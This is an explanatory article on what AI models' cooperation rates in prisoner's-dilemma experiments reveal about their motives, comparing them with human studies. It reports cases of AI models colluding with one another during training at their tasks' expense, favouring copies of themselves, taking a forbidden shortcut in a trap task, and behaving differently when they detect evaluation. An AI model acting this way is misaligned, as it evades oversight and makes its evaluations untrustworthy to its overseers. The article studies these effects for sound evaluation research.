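The planner gets the higher cooperation score whenever more than about 65 per cent of the games are indefinite, so the test designer's choice of games determines which agent looks more cooperative. People show a similar pattern. Dreber and colleagues note that in Dal Bó's experiment, economics students cooperated less than others in one-shot and fixed-length games but more in indefinite ones. In the noisy games at Harvard, however, economics students cooperated less.

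Reporting the two kinds of game separately would identify the planner, but it would not show that the other agent is kind. An agent that ignored the rules and picked the cooperative move 60 per cent of the time out of habit would get the same scores. A game in which defecting is better for both players would distinguish the kind agent from the habitual one. The kind agent would try to defect and succeed 60 per cent of the time, while the habitual agent would defect 40 per cent of the time.

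### How much concern a cooperative move requires

A single move in a one-shot game is also less revealing than it seems. Suppose that a player values each of the partner's points at α times one of its own, so that α is 0 for a selfish player and 1 for a player who counts both equally. The player should cooperate if the cost to itself is no more than α times the gain to the partner. With the Warwick payoffs and a partner who is going to cooperate, cooperating costs the player 2 points (48 instead of 50) and raises the partner's payoff by 36 (from 12 to 48). Cooperation is therefore worthwhile if

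2 ≤ 36α, which simplifies to α ≥ 1/18, or about 0.06.

If the partner defects, cooperating lowers the player's payoff by 13 points and raises the partner's by 25, so α must be at least 13/25, or 0.52. The table gives the same thresholds for the Osaka payoffs. It also covers an indefinite game with δ = 0.75 against a partner who plays Grim Trigger.

| Smallest α at which cooperating is worthwhile | Warwick payoffs | Osaka payoffs |
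|---|---|---|
| One-shot, partner cooperates | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| One-shot, partner defects | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Indefinite, partner plays Grim Trigger | −0.64 | −0.42 |

The thresholds in the last row are negative because cooperation also benefits the player. With the Warwick payoffs, cooperating throughout instead of always defecting earns the player 67 more points over an average match and the partner 105 more. Even a spiteful player, willing to give up 0.6 of a point to reduce the partner's score by one point, would do better to cooperate. A high cooperation rate in a long game is therefore almost no evidence of how much the player cares about the partner.

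In the one-shot game, whether a player should cooperate depends heavily on what they expect the partner to do. With the Warwick payoffs, a player with an α of 0.1 who thinks the partner is 90 per cent likely to cooperate should cooperate. A player with an α of 0.25 who thinks the chance is 40 per cent should defect, despite caring more than twice as much about the partner's payoff.

Choosing suitable payoffs can remove this problem. In the dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues gave to language models, cooperating always takes 1 point from the player and gives the partner 2, so the threshold is 0.5 whatever the player expects the partner to do. Even so, the newer models' defection in the one-shot version is weak evidence about their concern for others, because their prompt included an instruction to maximise their own points.

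### Comparisons that help to identify the motive

A single cooperation rate can't distinguish these motives, but comparing several rates can. The table shows what three kinds of player would do if each understood the game and made no errors, assuming that cooperation is clearly profitable in the indefinite game and that the first kind of player cares enough to cooperate even with a defector.

| Reason for cooperating | Indefinite game with a person | One-shot game or known last round with a person | One-shot game with a computer |
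|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for the partner | cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| Foresight about own payoff | cooperates | defects | defects |
| Habit | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |

A one-shot game has no later rounds, so a player who cooperates in it is probably acting from concern for the partner or from habit, not foresight. A computer partner helps separate concern from habit, because no other person benefits when the player cooperates. Lohse used computer partners in this way at Heidelberg. An indefinitely repeated game against a computer, as in the experiment by Duffy and colleagues, tests competence instead.

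These comparisons are harder to make with a language model. The prompt is the only evidence the model has that its partner is a person, and the model may treat a computer partner as if it had something to gain. Experimenters can partly solve the first problem by using real human partners who chat with the model.

In round ten of Affonso's games, the known last round, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated more than half the time, whereas people typically do so 10 to 20 per cent of the time. The model's written reasoning in that round still referred to fairness and mutual benefit, which gives some support to Affonso's suggestion that it values cooperation for its own sake.

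A fixed concern for the partner's points does not explain the model's behaviour well, though. With Affonso's payoffs, a player needs an α of at least 2/3 to cooperate in the last round if the partner cooperates, but only 1/4 if the partner defects. A player who cares enough to cooperate with a cooperator should therefore also cooperate with a defector. Over the whole match, however, Claude Opus 4.6 rarely cooperated after a defection. If it responded the same way in round ten, it was probably reciprocating, either because it considered that fair or because it was following Tit-for-Tat without noticing that the game was about to end.

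*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) looked for motives in an invented economy. Each model earned credits by doing tasks, paid 10 credits a round for its upkeep and faced shutdown if its balance fell below zero. It chose between packages of work that paid different amounts to itself and to another model. The choice was never revealed to the other model in the basic version, but future partners would see it in another version. Making choices public gives a selfish model more reason to be generous but should not change how much a model cares about its partner.

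OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 gave away more when their choices were public, which suggests that they acted partly out of foresight. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 hardly changed. It valued credits for nearly any other model as highly as credits for itself, and accepted its own shutdown to keep the other model running. Perrault and Wilder conclude that its cooperation was largely non-instrumental, meaning that it was not a means to something else. However, making choices public could not have revealed much foresight in Fable, because it was already generous in almost every choice and had little room to give more.

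Perrault and Wilder also varied one word, telling the model that the other instance, which shared its whole history, was either its "continuation" or its "fork". GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown if its continuation would receive 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for a fork. The model stood to gain the same amount either way, so Perrault and Wilder attribute the difference to concern for the other instance. But the model may have regarded its continuation as itself, which would make its choice closer to self-interest. It may also just have been sensitive to the wording.

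Reading a model's reasoning does not always settle questions about its motives. Perrault and Wilder could see only summaries of GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, and several of the changes in its behaviour barely appeared in them. They recommend combining several experiments that rest on different assumptions.

### Measuring capabilities and propensities separately

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli proposes breaking cooperative behaviour down into capabilities (what an agent can do) and propensities (what it tends to do), rather than starting from cooperation rates. For example, predicting other agents' responses is mainly a capability, while helping others even when it leaves the agent worse off is a propensity. Testers could then study each property in many situations, which would make that property easier to separate from reasoning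 ability and the effects of wording.

Tilli warns that a model may cooperate because it is bad at pursuing its goals, and that people may mistake this for safe behaviour. GPT-4o's random choices in the one-shot dilemma are an example. The Warwick results suggest the opposite danger, that people may mistake skilful self-interest for kindness. This danger probably matters more as models become better at adapting to the game.

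Other researchers have begun to build tests of this kind. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measures four propensities, including risk aversion and introversion, and reports that they lead to predictable differences in performance between models with similar capabilities. None of the four is concern for others. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) includes questions in which an agent would set back its stated objective by refusing to work with others. An agent that understands the situation and still refuses has shown a preference for independence that strategy can't explain.

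The tasks in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* remove the strategic problem in another way, by letting a model help without losing anything itself. They are better at revealing a lack of goodwill than at showing how strong goodwill is, since a model that helps when it loses nothing may stop when it has to give something up.

The same propensity can promote cooperation in some settings and conflict in others. A call for research proposals from the Cooperative AI Foundation gives punitiveness as an example. Concern for a partner can also harm outsiders. Perrault and Wilder discuss incidents in which OpenAI models cooperated with one another during training, often at the expense of their own tasks. If such agents do value one another's success, that isn't necessarily reassuring to the people supervising them.

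### The case for scoring behaviour

Someone choosing an agent for a particular job may care more about what it does than why. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) defines an agent as more cooperatively intelligent if it achieves mutual gains across a wider range of partners and settings. A selfish agent that reliably finds good agreements would therefore score well. That score may be enough for its owner if the agent works in long relationships with partners who can retaliate, as in many supply contracts.

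Perrault and Wilder also defend behavioural evidence, despite their interest in motives. They caution against dismissing a model's behaviour as unreal just because the model was guessing what people wanted. Models make such guesses all the time, and when their choices affect the real world, "the behavior itself is ultimately what counts".

Motives matter for predicting how an agent will behave in new conditions. Perrault and Wilder give the example of an agent that cooperates with a copy of itself. When their rewards conflict, the agent should keep cooperating if it values the copy's success, but stop if it cooperates only because they share a goal. In games where their goals coincide, its cooperation score would be the same with either motive.

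Testers often can't reproduce the conditions an agent will face. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a company whose agent meets other companies' agents doesn't know how those agents work, and that simulated agents may behave differently from the real ones. The less the company knows, the more it has to rely on tests of capability. This is a problem because, in the human experiments, the same ability was associated with more cooperation in some games and less in others.

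Tilli still thinks simulated dilemmas are useful for testing predictions. If researchers have measured an agent's foresight and concern for others separately, they can predict how it will play and then see whether it plays that way. A failed prediction might mean that they defined a property badly or left out an important one.

### Limits of the comparison with people

The Warwick students differed in test scores but were otherwise much alike. Two language models may differ in size, training data and what their developers rewarded, so a newer model differs from an older one in more than ability. Affonso found that a model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation did. The models in that study differed much less in how well they coordinated (62 to 85 per cent) than in how often they cooperated. Competence may therefore explain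 less of the difference in cooperation between models than it does between students.

Large numbers of games don't solve this problem. Affonso recorded 826,990 decisions, but they came from only 25 models made by seven developers. Running one model thousands of times gives a precise estimate of how it plays under the prompts used, but doesn't increase the number of models compared.

Models may also lack the stable dispositions that the inference depends on. People who are generous in one economic game tend to be generous in others, but Perrault and Wilder stress that changing the framing or the suggested role can dramatically alter how current models behave. They expect later models to be more consistent, because developers have commercial reasons to train agents that behave predictably over long periods. A cooperation score might then be better evidence of a model's dispositions than it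 is now.

Another difference is that students at Warwick earned money only through the game's payoffs, whereas a developer may have trained a model by rewarding cooperative answers regardless of the payoffs in the prompt. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that an agent is more likely to learn cooperative dispositions if its training rewards cooperative behaviour. A model could therefore cooperate in a one-shot game without being confused or strategic, so the human evidence is not grounds for assuming that its cooperation is always self-interested. But a tendency learned this way may not extend far beyond the situations used in training. Tilli adds that the propensities of current models come mainly from training to be helpful and harmless, so they are weak evidence about agents that developers will train for other purposes.

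People in a laboratory know they are in an experiment, and a model may also detect that it is being tested. In the OpenAI report *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, so a test can make a model look worse as well as better. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose or an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

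This may be why a hint about a task's purpose had a large effect in a small experiment by the LessWrong user peralice (2026), reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. With one added line describing the task as part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut 7 per cent of the time instead of 34 per cent. The older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. These figures come from a single task that was fairly obviously a trap.

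The general effect of such awareness on models is unclear. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model recognised tests much more often than earlier models did, with only modest effects on its behaviour. The company linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for the later Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic did not report whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

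A prisoner's dilemma is easy to recognise as a test, but its purpose is ambiguous. A model that treats it as a test of kindness has a reason to cooperate, while one that treats it as a test of strategic skill may defect in the same one-shot game. Perrault and Wilder saw an effect of this sort when they told models that they were in a repeated evaluation and that success meant a high average number of credits. GPT-5.6 Sol became much less generous, and Claude Fable 5.1 began to favour copies of itself. The prompt changed both the models' goal and their awareness of being tested, so the results can't separate the two effects. Experimenters could separate them by keeping the payoffs and the assigned goal fixed and varying only the stated purpose of the study.
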